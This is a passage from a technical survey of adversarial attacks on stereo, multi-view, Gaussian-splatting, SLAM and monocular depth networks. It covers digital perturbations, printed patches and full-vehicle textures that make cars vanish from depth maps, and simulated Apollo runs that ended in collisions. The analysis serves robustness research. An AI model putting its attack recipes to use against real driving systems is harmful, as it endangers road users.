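2. Compute the matching cost for every pixel and every candidate disparity.
3. Combine the costs of neighbouring pixels to reduce noise.
4. Turn the costs into probabilities and return the average disparity.

When the network is split between two candidates, the average in the last stage can create a surface at a depth that matches neither. With the cameras in the table, a network that gives equal probability to 20 metres (19.4 pixels) and 60 metres (6.5 pixels) returns the average of 13 pixels, which corresponds to 30 metres. An attacker can therefore cause a false depth by making the network uncertain, without having to make that depth look correct.

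Matching is ambiguous on blank walls and, as in optical flow, on repeated patterns. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, disparities that differ by a multiple of s match about equally well, which *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) writes as C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n. A fence 10 metres away whose bars are 8 pixels apart could equally well be at 8.3 or 12.6 metres.

### Perturbing both images

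*Stereopagnosia* (Wong, Mundhra and Soatto, 2020) gives the best theoretical reason to expect stereo to resist attack. Unlike a single image, two images determine the depth of a point if both cameras see it and its surface is smooth, has enough texture and looks the same from both positions. Where these conditions hold, classical algorithms can calculate depth without training, so a learned network is needed mainly where they fail. To change the estimated depth of a textured car, a perturbation would have to make the network ignore direct evidence.

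They showed experimentally that this is possible. They computed separate perturbations for the left and right images, with the same four budgets, from 0.002 to 0.02, that Wong, Cicek and Soatto had used against monocular networks. They tested three networks on 40 KITTI 2015 image pairs, with each image reduced to roughly half its width. The table gives the D1 error as a percentage of pixels.

| Network | No attack | One step, budget 0.002 | One step, budget 0.02 | 40 steps, budget 0.02 |
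|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 3.3 | 38.1 | 97.3 | 100 |
| DeepPruner | 1.2 | 5.9 | 59.9 | 100 |
| AANet | 1.3 | 4.2 | 42.1 | about 87 |

Random noise within the same budgets had almost no effect. At the smallest budget, most of the damage was in areas with little texture, such as the sky, as the theory predicts. At the largest budget, the iterative attacks also changed textured areas. Cars and people often kept their outlines but appeared at the wrong distance.

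Perturbing only one image was less effective overall but could still cause high error. At the largest budget, a one-step attack on the left image alone raised PSMNet's error to 97%, and the iterative attacks on one image raised the error of both PSMNet and DeepPruner above 90%.

Wong and colleagues attribute the differences between networks to how each one compares the images. AANet directly calculates the correlation between features, while PSMNet stacks the features and has to learn the comparison. This explanation is plausible, but the networks differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not isolate this one.

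The perturbations transferred only partly between networks, and better in some directions than others. After 40 steps at the largest budget, those computed for AANet raised PSMNet's error to 48%, while those for PSMNet raised AANet's to only 8%. One-step perturbations transferred better, with errors of 54% to 55% on PSMNet. Wong and colleagues suggest that perturbations for AANet transfer well because they target two-dimensional convolutions, which all three networks use. This explanation is doubtful because perturbations for PSMNet generally transferred best on the older KITTI 2012 images.

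An attacker would need access to both image streams, and the iterative attacks took about 30 seconds per image pair. The study therefore shows a weakness in the networks, but not that someone could exploit it on a moving car.

### What the geometry constrains

Perturbing the two images separately can give one physical point a different colour in each, which ordinary paint cannot do. Cheng, Healey and Wu (2021), in *Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching*, prevented this by making the same change to both pixels that show a given point and leaving points visible to only one camera unchanged. The table gives the percentage of pixels with a disparity error above 3 pixels on KITTI 2015.

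| Network | No attack | Same change in both images, budget 0.03 | Same change in both images, budget 0.06 | Separate changes, budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.2 | 54.8 | 83.7 | 89.9 |
| GANet | 0.1 | 29.9 | 68.7 | 79.1 |
| LEAStereo | 0.4 | 29.1 | 63.6 | 64.3 |

The constraint therefore reduced the damage considerably, but doubling the budget restored most of it. The gap in average error was larger than the gap in these shares. At the same budget, GANet's average error was 3.9 pixels with the constraint and 23.8 pixels without it.

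The constraint preserves the matching cost of the correct match, but an attacker can still lower the cost of a wrong one. Suppose a point has a brightness of 100 in the left image and 102 in the right, and a wrong candidate in the right image has a brightness of 116. The costs are the differences in brightness, 2 for the correct match and 16 for the wrong one. If the attacker adds 8 to the point in both images, the cost of the correct match is still 2. But the wrong candidate is a different point in the scene, so the attacker can subtract 8 from it. The candidate and the point in the left image then both have a brightness of 108, and the cost of the wrong match falls to zero.

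Learned features add another weakness, because the feature at a pixel also depends on the surrounding pixels, which differ between the views. *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* (2024) describes an attack that increases the difference between the two images' features and reports that the networks are most sensitive to differences in their early layers.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the learned features used for matching with the census transform, which records only whether each neighbouring pixel is at least as bright as the central one. When the attack made the same change to both images with a budget of 0.06, this network's error was only 6%. The brightness comparison gives an attacker no useful gradient, so Cheng and colleagues attacked a smooth approximation of it. But the approximation was so steep that its gradient may also have been uninformative, in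 which case the 6% figure overstates the network's robustness.

### Patches that both cameras see

A printed patch also has to appear at matching positions in both images. Liu and colleagues optimised patches under this constraint for nine networks, attacking each of the four stages in turn. The patches generally worked on the network they were made for but rarely on others. Among the 72 ordered pairs of different networks, the D1 error within the patch was below 10% in 85% of pairs when the attack targeted features, and in all pairs when it targeted either of the last two stages. By contrast, the attacks in *Stereopagnosia*, where the attacker could change both images freely, partly transferred between networks.

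The researchers then searched among simple visual patterns, including repeated ones, instead of optimising individual pixels. The patterns they found made 62% to 90% of the patch's pixels wrong on the networks used in the search, and more than 50% wrong in 60% of the transfer pairs. One of the nine networks, Monster, combines stereo matching with monocular depth, but its error was still 75%. Three classical, non-learning algorithms (SGM, SGBM and ELAS) also produced distorted disparities in the published examples, so ambiguous matching is a weakness of stereo itself, not just of neural networks.

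In a test with a real ground vehicle, the error rate was 91% when the patch was 2 to 4 metres away and 22% at 8 to 10 metres. At 3 metres, a pixel can count as wrong when its depth is off by only about 16 centimetres, so the high error rate at close range does not necessarily mean the errors are dangerous.

A repeated texture alone may not be enough to fool a stereo network. When Xing and colleagues placed a simple one 7 metres from the camera, RAFT-Stereo estimated 7.1 metres. They then optimised the pattern's structure to push the predicted disparity towards zero, which corresponds to an infinite distance. On STTR, a transformer network, this raised the error to 92%, measured by their version of the D1 metric, which counts only pixels that appear much too far away. Printed patches also affected the tested networks and a commercial stereo camera, but the errors on the networks were smaller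 than in the digital tests. An attacker can also create false matches without a printed pattern by aiming light at a drone's stereo cameras.

### A texture over the whole vehicle

A flat patch covers only part of a car and may be hard to see from the side. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, optimised a texture for a vehicle's entire surface, as others had already done against monocular models. For each training scene, they rendered the textured vehicle from the calibrated positions of the left and right cameras. This gave every point on the surface the correct disparity, so the texture had to cause errors in the network's output even though the two views were geometrically consistent.

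The attack aimed to merge the vehicle into its background. It optimised the texture so that the vehicle's average predicted depth matched the depth measured just outside its outline. It matched the upper and lower parts separately, because the road beside the wheels is much closer than the scene behind the roof. Pushing the vehicle's depth to infinity would have left a clearly outlined, car-shaped hole in the depth map.

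The tests covered PSMNet, GA-Net, RAFT-Stereo, CREStereo and AnyStereo in the driving simulator CARLA, with vehicles 3 to 30 metres away, facing in all directions, and in varied light and weather. The table gives the share of the vehicle's pixels that still differed clearly from the background, and the share whose predicted depth differed from the prediction for an ordinary vehicle. The ranges cover the results for all five networks.

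| Texture | Still distinct from the background | Changed depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57–79% | 1–9% |
| Random | 58–79% | 2–5% |
| Two earlier stereo patches | 41–61% | 8–18% |
| Full vehicle texture | 6–8% | 55–60% |

Consistency between the views was essential. When training reused the left camera's viewpoint for the right image, the texture changed only about 2% of the vehicle's pixels. With correct rendering but an ordinary hiding objective, it changed 52%, but 41% of the pixels remained distinct from the background. Only correct rendering and the merging objective together made the vehicle nearly disappear.

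The first column of results uses a loose threshold, counting a pixel as distinct only if its value differs from the background by more than 20. The paper gives no unit. If the unit is metres, a car 10 metres away in front of a wall 29 metres away would count as merged even without an attack. The two measures also seem inconsistent for RAFT-Stereo. The share of distinct pixels fell from 79% to 8%, so at least 70% of pixels should have changed if the background stayed the same, but the paper reports 57%. The texture may also have changed the predicted depth of the background, or the researchers may have applied an unstated threshold.

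With the merged vehicle, 62% to 76% of simulated runs using Baidu's Apollo driving software ended in a collision, compared with none for the ordinary texture and 4% to 17% for the two earlier patches.

A texture optimised on PSMNet transferred well to GA-Net, which has a similar design, leaving 9% of the pixels distinct. On RAFT-Stereo, which refines its estimate repeatedly, 13% remained distinct. The texture transferred much better than the pixel-optimised patches, perhaps because it covers far more of the object, but Zhao and colleagues report only these two target networks.

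The physical test used a 1:30 scale model car and two phones as cameras. Over 300 image pairs, between 7% and 10% of the car's pixels remained distinct, compared with 40% to 56% for an ordinary model. The test shows that the printed colours still work with real cameras and lighting, but it is weaker evidence about the geometry. A baseline of 54 centimetres becomes 1.8 centimetres at that scale, which is less than the width of a phone, so the images probably did not reproduce the disparities of a full-size car.

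## Errors shared across views, tasks and time

A stereo network compares two images from cameras at known positions. Newer models take many images from unknown positions and estimate the cameras' positions together with the scene, so an error in one estimate can distort the others. When a camera moves, errors can also add up over time, because the software calculates each new position from the previous one.

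### Several outputs from one backbone

VGGT (Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer) builds on DINOv2 and adds a camera vector for each image to the vectors for its square patches. Some attention layers work within one image, and others connect all the images. These layers form a shared backbone, and separate output branches convert its features into camera positions, depth maps, point maps and tracks.

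The outputs overlap. Suppose a camera at position c has orientation R, and one of its pixels has depth Z and the viewing ray r = (u/f, v/f, 1). The point in the scene is then

P = c + Z · Rr

The point map gives P directly, while the other branches give c, R and Z. An error in Z at one pixel moves only one point, but a 1° error in one camera's R can shift every point that is 20 metres from that camera by about 35 centimetres.

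Comparing the two versions of P would reveal an error in a single branch, but it might not reveal one in the backbone, whose features feed every branch. For example, if an attack halves both the depth Z at every pixel and the distances between the cameras, the whole reconstructed scene shrinks by half, and the outputs still agree with each other and with the images.

Much of VGGT's geometry depends on a small part of its backbone. Bratulić and colleagues found that the attention heads (parallel units within a layer) that match points across views are mostly in layers 10 to 16 of 24. Disabling four of these heads in one layer made the estimated camera geometry much worse, while disabling heads in random early or late layers had almost no effect. An attack that disrupts this matching would probably affect several outputs at once, although nobody has shown that existing attacks work this way.

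### Collapsing a reconstruction

An attack published in August 2026 shows damage to several outputs. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, trained a generator, a network that takes all the images of a scene and returns a perturbation for each of them in one pass. Its main training loss is the average distance of VGGT's predicted points from the origin of the coordinate system:

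L = (1/|P|) Σ ‖p‖, summed over all points p in the predicted cloud P

Minimising this loss pulls the whole cloud towards a single point. A second loss keeps the perturbation hard to see. It reduced the average change to the images from about 25 steps to about 8 on the 255-step colour scale.

They measured the damage with the Chamfer distance between the clean cloud P and the attacked cloud Q. For each point in one cloud, this measure finds the nearest point in the other:

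CD(P, Q) = (1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} min_{q∈Q} ‖p − q‖ + (1/|Q|) Σ_{q∈Q} min_{p∈P} ‖q − p‖

Some versions square the distances. Without squaring, if P has points at 0 and 10 on a line and Q has points at 0 and 4, the two averages are 3 and 2, so the Chamfer distance is 5. The table gives results for CO3D, which contains photographs of common objects from many viewpoints, and LLFF, another collection of real scenes.

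| Perturbation | CO3D, 1 view | CO3D, 8 views | CO3D, 25 views | LLFF, 25 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.678 | 0.671 | 0.672 | 0.982 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.673 | 0.671 | 0.659 | 1.043 |
| PGD, 10 iterations | 1.442 | 1.890 | 1.913 | 1.834 |
| PGD, 20 iterations | 1.889 | 1.958 | 2.00 | 1.925 |
| Generator | 1.995 | 2.011 | 2.047 | 1.910 |

The universal perturbation did no more damage than noise on CO3D. Song and colleagues argue that one fixed pattern cannot adapt to the geometry of different scenes. Noise had about a third of the generator's effect on CO3D, though they call the effect of noise negligible.

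On LLFF with 25 views, 20 iterations of PGD did slightly more damage than the generator, although the paper states that the generator did the most in every configuration. A longer PGD attack might do better elsewhere too. Some of the generator's training scenes came from CO3D, but none came from LLFF. The generator's clearest advantage is speed, as it needed 50 to 500 milliseconds per scene, compared with 25 to 200 seconds for PGD.

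The attack loss used only the point cloud, but VGGT's depth maps and camera poses (positions and orientations) also got worse. Song and colleagues attribute this to the shared backbone, which is plausible, but they did not compare VGGT with a version with separate backbones. They show the damage to depth and pose in graphs and images, so its size is harder to compare with the point-cloud results.

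The Chamfer distance also doesn't distinguish a distorted scene from a correctly shaped scene that is too small, and the training loss rewards both. Uniform shrinkage would be much less serious for a model that reconstructs scenes of unknown scale, because a user could correct it with one measured length. Measuring the distance again after aligning the scale of the two point clouds would separate the two errors.

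### Why the views need a common error

The generator exchanges information between the images while it computes their perturbations. Without this exchange, the attack weakened as the number of views increased. With 32 views, VGGT recovered fragmented but recognisable parts of the scene.

Suppose 25 views each contribute an estimate of a point's depth, and the perturbations typically cause a 1-metre error in each. If the errors are independent, the error of the average is typically 1/√25, or 0.2 metres. If all 25 errors have the same sign and size, the average is still wrong by 1 metre. VGGT doesn't take a plain average, but its attention layers also combine evidence from many views, so unrelated errors can partly cancel.

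VGGT's ability to infer hidden matches may also help it recover. When Bratulić and colleagues masked small parts of one image in a pair, about half of the attention heads that had matched those parts still matched them, and the estimated camera geometry became only slightly less accurate.

When PGD optimises all the images against one loss, each image's gradient depends on the others, so PGD coordinates the views without a special mechanism. This may explain why the attack remained strong with 25 views.

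Training the generator requires access to VGGT's gradients, and the attack must digitally change every image before VGGT receives it. An attacker who could only place an object in the scene could not change each view separately, a limit that also applies to printed patches used against stereo cameras.

### Feed-forward Gaussian splatting

Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a large number of small, coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids called Gaussians. To render a view, the software sorts the Gaussians by distance and blends them from front to back:

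colour = Σⱼ cⱼαⱼ · (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αⱼ₋₁)

Here cⱼ is the colour of Gaussian j and αⱼ is its opacity. A Gaussian with an opacity of 0.9 reduces the contribution of everything behind it to a tenth. One false Gaussian near the camera can therefore hide correct surfaces farther away.

The original method optimises the Gaussians separately for each scene. Feed-forward models instead predict them from a few images in one pass, usually one Gaussian per input pixel. This makes them fast, but it also means an attacker can differentiate through a single network.

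In *AdvSplat*, Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) attacked three such models, DepthSplat, NoPoSplat and AnySplat, using 50 iterations of PGD, a budget of 8/255 and two input images per scene. Only DepthSplat requires the camera positions. The attack increased the difference between the input images and the model's renderings from the same positions. The researchers then measured the quality of views from new positions.

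The main score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls by 10 decibels when the mean squared error grows tenfold. The table gives PSNR in decibels for two datasets of indoor and outdoor scenes. The last column gives the lowest score from a perturbation computed on one of the other two models.

| Model | RE10K, clean | RE10K, attacked | DL3DV, clean | DL3DV, attacked | RE10K, perturbation from another model |
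|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 21.1 | 6.8 | 22.2 | 6.5 | 20.1 |
| NoPoSplat | 22.5 | 8.8 | 21.9 | 11.4 | 22.0 |
| AnySplat | 18.9 | 10.2 | 19.3 | 14.4 | 17.9 |

On RE10K, DepthSplat's typical colour error rose from about 22 to 116 on a 255-step scale. The perturbations barely transferred, as in the results for single-image and stereo networks.

Qiao and colleagues also developed two attacks that need only the model's outputs. These attacks change the coarse patterns in each block of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves fewer values to search. On RE10K, one of them raised DepthSplat's LPIPS, a learned score of visible difference, from 0.228 to 0.581, almost as high as the 0.594 reached by the white-box attack. The researchers describe these attacks as query-efficient, but their settings of 10,000 iterations with 40 samples each imply at least 400,000 runs of the model per scene.

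All these scores are computed from rendered images, so they do not directly measure how much the geometry changed. The published examples show large changes in the colours and opacities of the Gaussians. In NoPoSplat and AnySplat, the coordinate system can also shift, so an image rendered from the requested camera position shows the scene from the wrong viewpoint. Even a well-shaped scene would then get a low PSNR.

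PSNR can improve even as the damage gets worse. In one scene, increasing the attack budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the PSNR from 4.4 to 7.2, because the rendering became almost entirely white and the real scene contained many pale areas.

### One perturbation for detection and depth

A separate object detector may still detect a car that disappears from a depth map. *BiTAA* (Zhang, Zhou and Yin, 2025) attacked this safeguard by optimising a vehicle's appearance against a detector and a depth network together. The two networks share no backbone, but they receive the same image and probably rely on some of the same textures and edges.

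The researchers represented the vehicle as a set of Gaussians with 14 adjustable values each, and rendered it from several viewpoints. Penalties kept its shape close to the original and its colour changes small. One loss lowered the detector's highest confidence in any vehicle. The other compared the attacked depth d with the clean depth d⁰ inside the vehicle's region:

average of (log d − log d⁰ − sβ)²

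The vehicle should appear farther away when s = +1 and nearer when s = −1. The value β sets the size of the change. The largest β used was 0.10, which corresponds to a distance 10.5% too large or 9.5% too small. At that β with s = +1, a car at 20 metres would appear at about 22 metres.

The experiments used three detectors and three depth networks, including Depth Anything. The best reported results are a mean average precision of 15.03% for detection and an absolute relative error of 0.199 for depth. Mean average precision summarises missed and false detections, and lower values mean a more successful attack. The depth score includes errors that the network makes without an attack, so it overstates the attack's effect.

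To measure how damage spreads between tasks, BiTAA also optimises the vehicle against one task and evaluates it on the other. It scores the damage as the relative change from each network's clean result. BiTAA reports that damage carries over between tasks, and that the amount clearly depends on which task was attacked. Using separate networks for detection and depth therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

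### Does learning several tasks help?

The evidence from VGGT suggests that a shared backbone is a weakness, but other evidence suggests that learning several tasks makes a network harder to attack. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found on two datasets that attacks became harder as they targeted more tasks. Their results also suggest that training on several tasks makes a network more robust to attacks on a single one.

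A short calculation shows when the number of targeted tasks should matter. Suppose an attacker tries to increase the average loss of M tasks. Each task has a gradient with an average squared length of σ², and ρ measures how closely the gradients of different tasks agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The average squared length of the combined gradient is

σ² · [1 + (M − 1)ρ] / M

When four tasks have unrelated gradients, their combined gradient is half as long as that of one task, so a small perturbation does less damage. When the gradients are correlated with ρ = 0.8, the combined gradient is only 8% shorter. Depth, camera pose and 3D points describe the same geometry, so their gradients may be similar enough that targeting all of them is only slightly harder than targeting one.

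This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who targets only one task. The evidence for that case is the experimental finding by Mao and colleagues, which predates SegPGD and CosPGD. The experiments would have to be repeated with current attacks to establish how much protection remains.

The findings on VGGT are compatible with those of Mao and colleagues. Training on several tasks could make a network harder to attack, even though a successful attack could damage more outputs. VGGT was trained to predict cameras, depth, points and tracks, and 20 iterations of PGD caused severe errors. Without a comparison to an otherwise identical single-task model, this result does not show whether the additional tasks made VGGT harder or easier to attack.

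Attacks can also show which tasks depend on the same information. *UniNet* (2021), which presents a network for detection, segmentation and depth, uses them this way. If an attack on depth also damages segmentation, the two tasks probably rely on some of the same features. A system designer could use such tests to choose a second task that is less likely to fail at the same time as the first.

### How small errors become a wrong path

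Visual odometry estimates the camera's movement between successive frames and adds these movements together to estimate its position. An error in one movement estimate therefore remains in every later position estimate, and a heading error also changes the estimated direction of all later movement.

Suppose the estimated heading drifts by a constant κ radians per metre while the vehicle travels straight. After s metres the heading error is κs, so after L metres the sideways error is approximately

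∫₀ᴸ κs ds = κL²/2

A drift of 0.01° (0.000175 radians) per metre produces a sideways error of about 0.9 metres after 100 metres and 14 metres after 400 metres. The error grows with the square of the distance travelled.

Random heading errors accumulate more slowly than errors in a constant direction. If each metre adds an independent heading error of typically 0.01°, the sideways error after L metres is typically κL^(3/2)/√3, where κ is the typical error per metre in radians. This gives 0.1 metres after 100 metres and 0.8 metres after 400. An attacker who pushes every estimate slightly in the same direction therefore does far more damage than one who only adds noise of the same size.

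The error can also keep growing after the patch leaves the camera's view. If the patch has turned the estimated heading by 1°, the estimated position drifts by another 1.7 metres over the next 100 metres, even if every later movement estimate is correct.

Depth errors can change the estimated length of a camera's path. The stereo formula also applies to a camera that moves sideways, with the distance moved replacing the baseline, so a depth that is 10% too large implies a movement that is 10% too long. If an attack rescaled the whole predicted scene, as those by Wong and colleagues did, a SLAM system that relied on the depth network for scale could overestimate every distance travelled.

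### What loop closure corrects

SLAM systems use loop closure to reduce accumulated errors. When the camera returns to a place it has seen before, the system recognises the place and compares the two visits. If the estimated path ends 2 metres from its start, but the images show that the camera is back at the same point, the system adjusts the whole path to remove the gap. If the path has 400 equally uncertain steps, the system changes each by about 5 millimetres.

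The system can make this correction only when the car returns to a place it has already visited, which may never happen on a one-way journey. Until then, the car's estimated position remains wrong. The system also can't identify from the gap which steps caused it, so if one short attack caused the whole error, the correction may distort accurate parts of the path.

A constant scale error leaves no gap for loop closure to correct, because a closed path enlarged by 10% is still closed. Loop closure also depends on recognising the earlier place in the images, and an attack that changes the visual features can prevent that. If two different places look alike, a false match can distort a correct path.

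### Attacks on odometry and SLAM

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (Gkeka, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies from 2022 that attacked visual odometry directly. Nemcovsky and colleagues tested adversarial patches against a learned odometry model, using synthetic images and recordings from a drone in an indoor arena. Chawla and colleagues used PGD to attack networks that estimate the camera's movement and tested whether the perturbations transferred.

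Gkeka and colleagues attacked a complete SLAM system, GCN-SLAM, which uses a neural network to find distinctive points in each image and the established program ORB-SLAM2 to match them, estimate the path and close loops. They computed one-step perturbations on an ordinary image classifier, without using the gradients of GCN-SLAM's network. They then added the perturbations to indoor recordings from the TUM dataset, which contain both colour and depth images.

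The absolute trajectory error is the average distance between the estimated and true camera positions. For attacks that changed every colour image, the table gives this error in metres and the share of frames for which the system found no position. If the colour scale runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.10 is about 26 steps on the 255-step scale.

| Recording | No attack | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 | Budget 0.30 | Lost frames, no attack | Lost frames, budget 0.10 |
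|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0% | 76% |
| floor | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 14% | 27% |
| desk | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0% | 0% |
| desk2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| room | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0% | 39% |

The trajectory error alone understates some failures. Gkeka and colleagues used the last known position for each lost frame, which adds little error if the camera doesn't move far afterwards. In the 360 recording, the system lost three-quarters of the frames, but the average error was only 0.39 metres.

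They attribute the failures to the positions of the features. Without an attack, the network found points on the outlines of objects. The perturbations created new points in flat areas and moved others, differently in each frame, so the system matched points that did not belong together. A targeted version of the attack was stronger when they chose a different target class for each image than when they used the same class throughout.

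Variation between images therefore helped this attack, whereas the attack on VGGT needed coordination, perhaps because their goals differed. An attacker only has to prevent consistent matches to make a SLAM system lose its position, but the errors have to agree to make many views support the same false geometry.

In one experiment on the room recording, errors from attacked frames appear to have persisted into later frames. The attack targeted a frame only if the system had taken unusually long to process the previous one. It targeted 39% of the frames, but the trajectory error was 0.61 metres, nearly the same as when every frame was attacked. The error rose sharply after frame 880, which the paper attributes to earlier attacked frames.

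Lost tracking is another possible explanation for the sharp rise. The system lost 38% of the frames in this experiment. If these were the last frames, as they were when every frame was attacked, tracking stopped shortly before the rise. Much of the increase may then come from comparing the moving camera's position with its last known position, rather than from gradual drift.

The study also lacks a test with random noise of the same strength. Perturbations from three different classifiers had very similar effects, so the system may have been sensitive to any fine pattern that changes between frames. Some results were also erratic. When the attack covered only detected objects in the desk2 recording, the system lost 92% of the frames at a budget of 0.005 but none at 0.05. Repeated runs would show how much of this difference was due to chance.

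Perturbing the depth images was even more harmful, and the system could not estimate its position in any frame. ORB-SLAM2 uses depth to place each feature in three dimensions and match it with later frames, so errors in depth affect most of its calculations. These depth images came from a sensor. When a network predicts depth from the colour image instead, an attacker could try to cause similar errors without access to a depth sensor, but Gkeka and colleagues did not test this.

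### Finding the point of failure

Tests at fixed perturbation budgets can miss an abrupt failure. *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, a framework by Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), searches for the severity at which a system's error first exceeds a chosen limit. It tests a mild and a severe condition, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the latest pass and the latest failure. It applies fog, rain, dirty lenses, dropped frames and similar conditions, rather than perturbations optimised against the system.

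The framework describes these conditions in physical units. For fog with visibility V, the share of light that reaches the camera from a surface at distance d is

t = exp(−3.912 d/V)

When visibility falls from 24 to 21 metres, this share drops from 20% to 16% for a surface 10 metres away. On a KITTI sequence converted to night, the same drop in visibility raised ORB-SLAM3's trajectory error from 0.3 to 28.3 metres. Its feature matching was apparently already close to failure at 24 metres, which a test at that visibility alone would not have revealed.

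The search assumes that a system which passes at one severity also passes at every milder one. GCN-SLAM's erratic results show that this is not always true, so an evaluator should repeat the tests near the boundary and check some milder conditions. The same procedure could find the smallest budget at which an optimised attack makes a SLAM system fail. Hefny and colleagues tested only natural and technical disturbances, and an optimised attack might cause failure with a much smaller change.

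## Perturbations placed in the scene or on the camera

An attacker can change the image a camera records, without access to the image data, by altering an object in the camera's view or the camera itself. In 2020, Yamanaka and colleagues described their printed patches as the first physical attack on depth estimation. Other groups have since tried textures that cover a whole vehicle, generated objects, projected light, extra lenses and scratches on the lens.

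The results come from three kinds of test that need to be distinguished. In a digital test, researchers paste or render the perturbation into images. This allows thousands of views but misses physical effects that aren't simulated. A scale-model test uses a real camera, light and print. But a network trained on streets treats a toy car as a full-size one, so its errors in metres are not real distances. Full-size tests avoid both problems, but they are few and small.

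### What a physical pattern has to survive

A printed perturbation changes before it reaches the network, unlike a digital one, which arrives exactly as the attacker computed it. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a detail 1 centimetre wide covers one pixel at 7 metres but only a fifth of a pixel at 35 metres, where the sensor blends it with the surrounding detail. Turning a flat patch 60° away from the camera halves its width in the image. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and sun, shadow and exposure alter the colours they can. The camera then adjusts contrast and compresses the picture.

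The standard answer is to optimise the pattern p over many random versions of these changes:

maximise E[ℓ(f(t(p)), y)], with t drawn at random from T

Here t is one combination of size, angle, lighting and background, and T is the range of combinations the attacker expects. At each step the attacker samples a few combinations, computes the gradient for each and uses the average to update the pattern. Suppose one pattern causes a 12-metre error from the front and a 1-metre error from the side, while another causes a 7-metre error from both. An attacker who considers only the front would choose the first pattern, but the second has the higher average error over the two views, 7 metres compared with 6.5.

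Because the method maximises an average, it does not guarantee an error from any particular view. A pattern that causes a 20-metre error from the front and none from the side would have a higher average than both of the others. The method also optimises the pattern only for conditions that T includes and that the simulation reproduces well.

The simulated views have to be geometrically possible too. Cheng, Liang and colleagues, in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (2022), pasted a patched object into random street scenes and calculated its vertical position from its size. A car shrunk to half its size is placed closer to the horizon, where a real car would appear at twice the distance. They also varied rotation, brightness and saturation. In digital tests at distances from 7 to 35 metres, these random transformations increased the attack's effect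 by 41%.

### A patch on a car

The patch by Cheng and colleagues covers a ninth of a car's rear and looks like dirt or rust. Its loss is computed over the whole car, and earlier comparisons have shown how far the errors from such patches spread over an object. The digital test used 100 KITTI scenes with the object 7 metres away. The table gives the average depth error in metres.

| Model | Car | Traffic barrier | Pedestrian |
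|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 16.8 | 8.3 | 14.1 |
| DepthHints | 15.2 | 4.5 | 13.2 |
| ManyDepth | 6.3 | 3.6 | 10.2 |

The paper's claim that the depth error is at least 6 metres on every model holds for cars and pedestrians but not for barriers. On Monodepth2, the depth of 65% of the car's pixels was wrong by 10 metres or more. The error shrank with distance but stayed above 3 metres at distances up to 35 metres.

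The strongest evidence from full-size tests of these attacks comes from the same study. The researchers recorded a real car on three driving routes, with and without the patch. The average depth error was 7.8 metres over 1,278 frames with the patch, compared with 0.6 metres over 1,291 frames without it. With the patch, the average error exceeded 6 metres on each route.

They also back-projected each depth map into a point cloud and ran PointPillars, a 3D object detector, on the result. It found the car in 90.70% of the frames without the patch and 5.16% of those with it. The patched recordings last more than four minutes in total and include turns, shadows and changing light, so the effect survived the camera's movement. But this detector uses only the estimated depth, so the result doesn't show that a detector using the colour image would also miss the car.

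The road test covered one target vehicle, and the drives with and without the patch were separate, so their frames do not match one to one. The results are averages for each route, which hide how the error varied with distance. They also cover only the car, so they don't show whether the patch changed the estimated depth of the surrounding road.

### A texture over the whole car

In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) covered the whole vehicle with 3D²Fool, a small repeating pattern. They optimised it on 8,400 images from the CARLA simulator, taken from all directions at 3 to 15 metres. They added glare, shadow, rain and fog to the usual random changes, and penalised colours that a printer would struggle to reproduce.

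The digital evaluation used 6,124 CARLA images, with several vehicle types and four kinds of weather. The error in the table is the average difference, in metres, from the model's depth estimate for an ordinary vehicle.

| Model | Error with random colours | Error with optimised texture | Share of vehicle wrong by more than 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 3.1 | 12.8 | 50% |
| DepthHints | 2.8 | 10.3 | 41% |
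| ManyDepth | 1.1 | 6.8 | 25% |
| RobustDepth | 0.2 | 2.2 | 3% |

Zheng and colleagues describe the vehicle as vanishing almost completely. Their example images support this, but even on Monodepth2 the depth error was less than 10 metres for half of the vehicle's pixels. The attack had little effect on RobustDepth. Its developers had trained it on simulated bad weather, which probably made it less sensitive to surface appearance generally, since random colours barely affected it either.

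On Monodepth2, the texture caused an error from every direction tested. The error exceeded 20 metres when the texture was viewed roughly from either side, where it fills the largest area. The error was smaller where little of the texture was visible or the surface sloped steeply, and it declined at distances beyond about 9 metres. Sun and rain reduced the average error by less than 4%. Fog increased it, but Monodepth2 is less accurate in fog even without an attack, so the texture may not have caused the increase. The same pattern caused errors of 15.1 metres on buses and 8.4 metres on pedestrians.

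The physical test used a 1:24 scale model of a Tesla and 300 phone photographs, with Monodepth2 as the only target. The depth error was 10.2 metres outdoors and 10.7 metres indoors, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 metres for the unpainted model. A car at this scale, 50 centimetres from the phone, looks like a real car 12 metres away, so these errors are distances at full-size scale. The test shows that the texture still works after being printed and photographed, but not what it would do on a full-size car in traffic.

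### An object that did not belong to the scene

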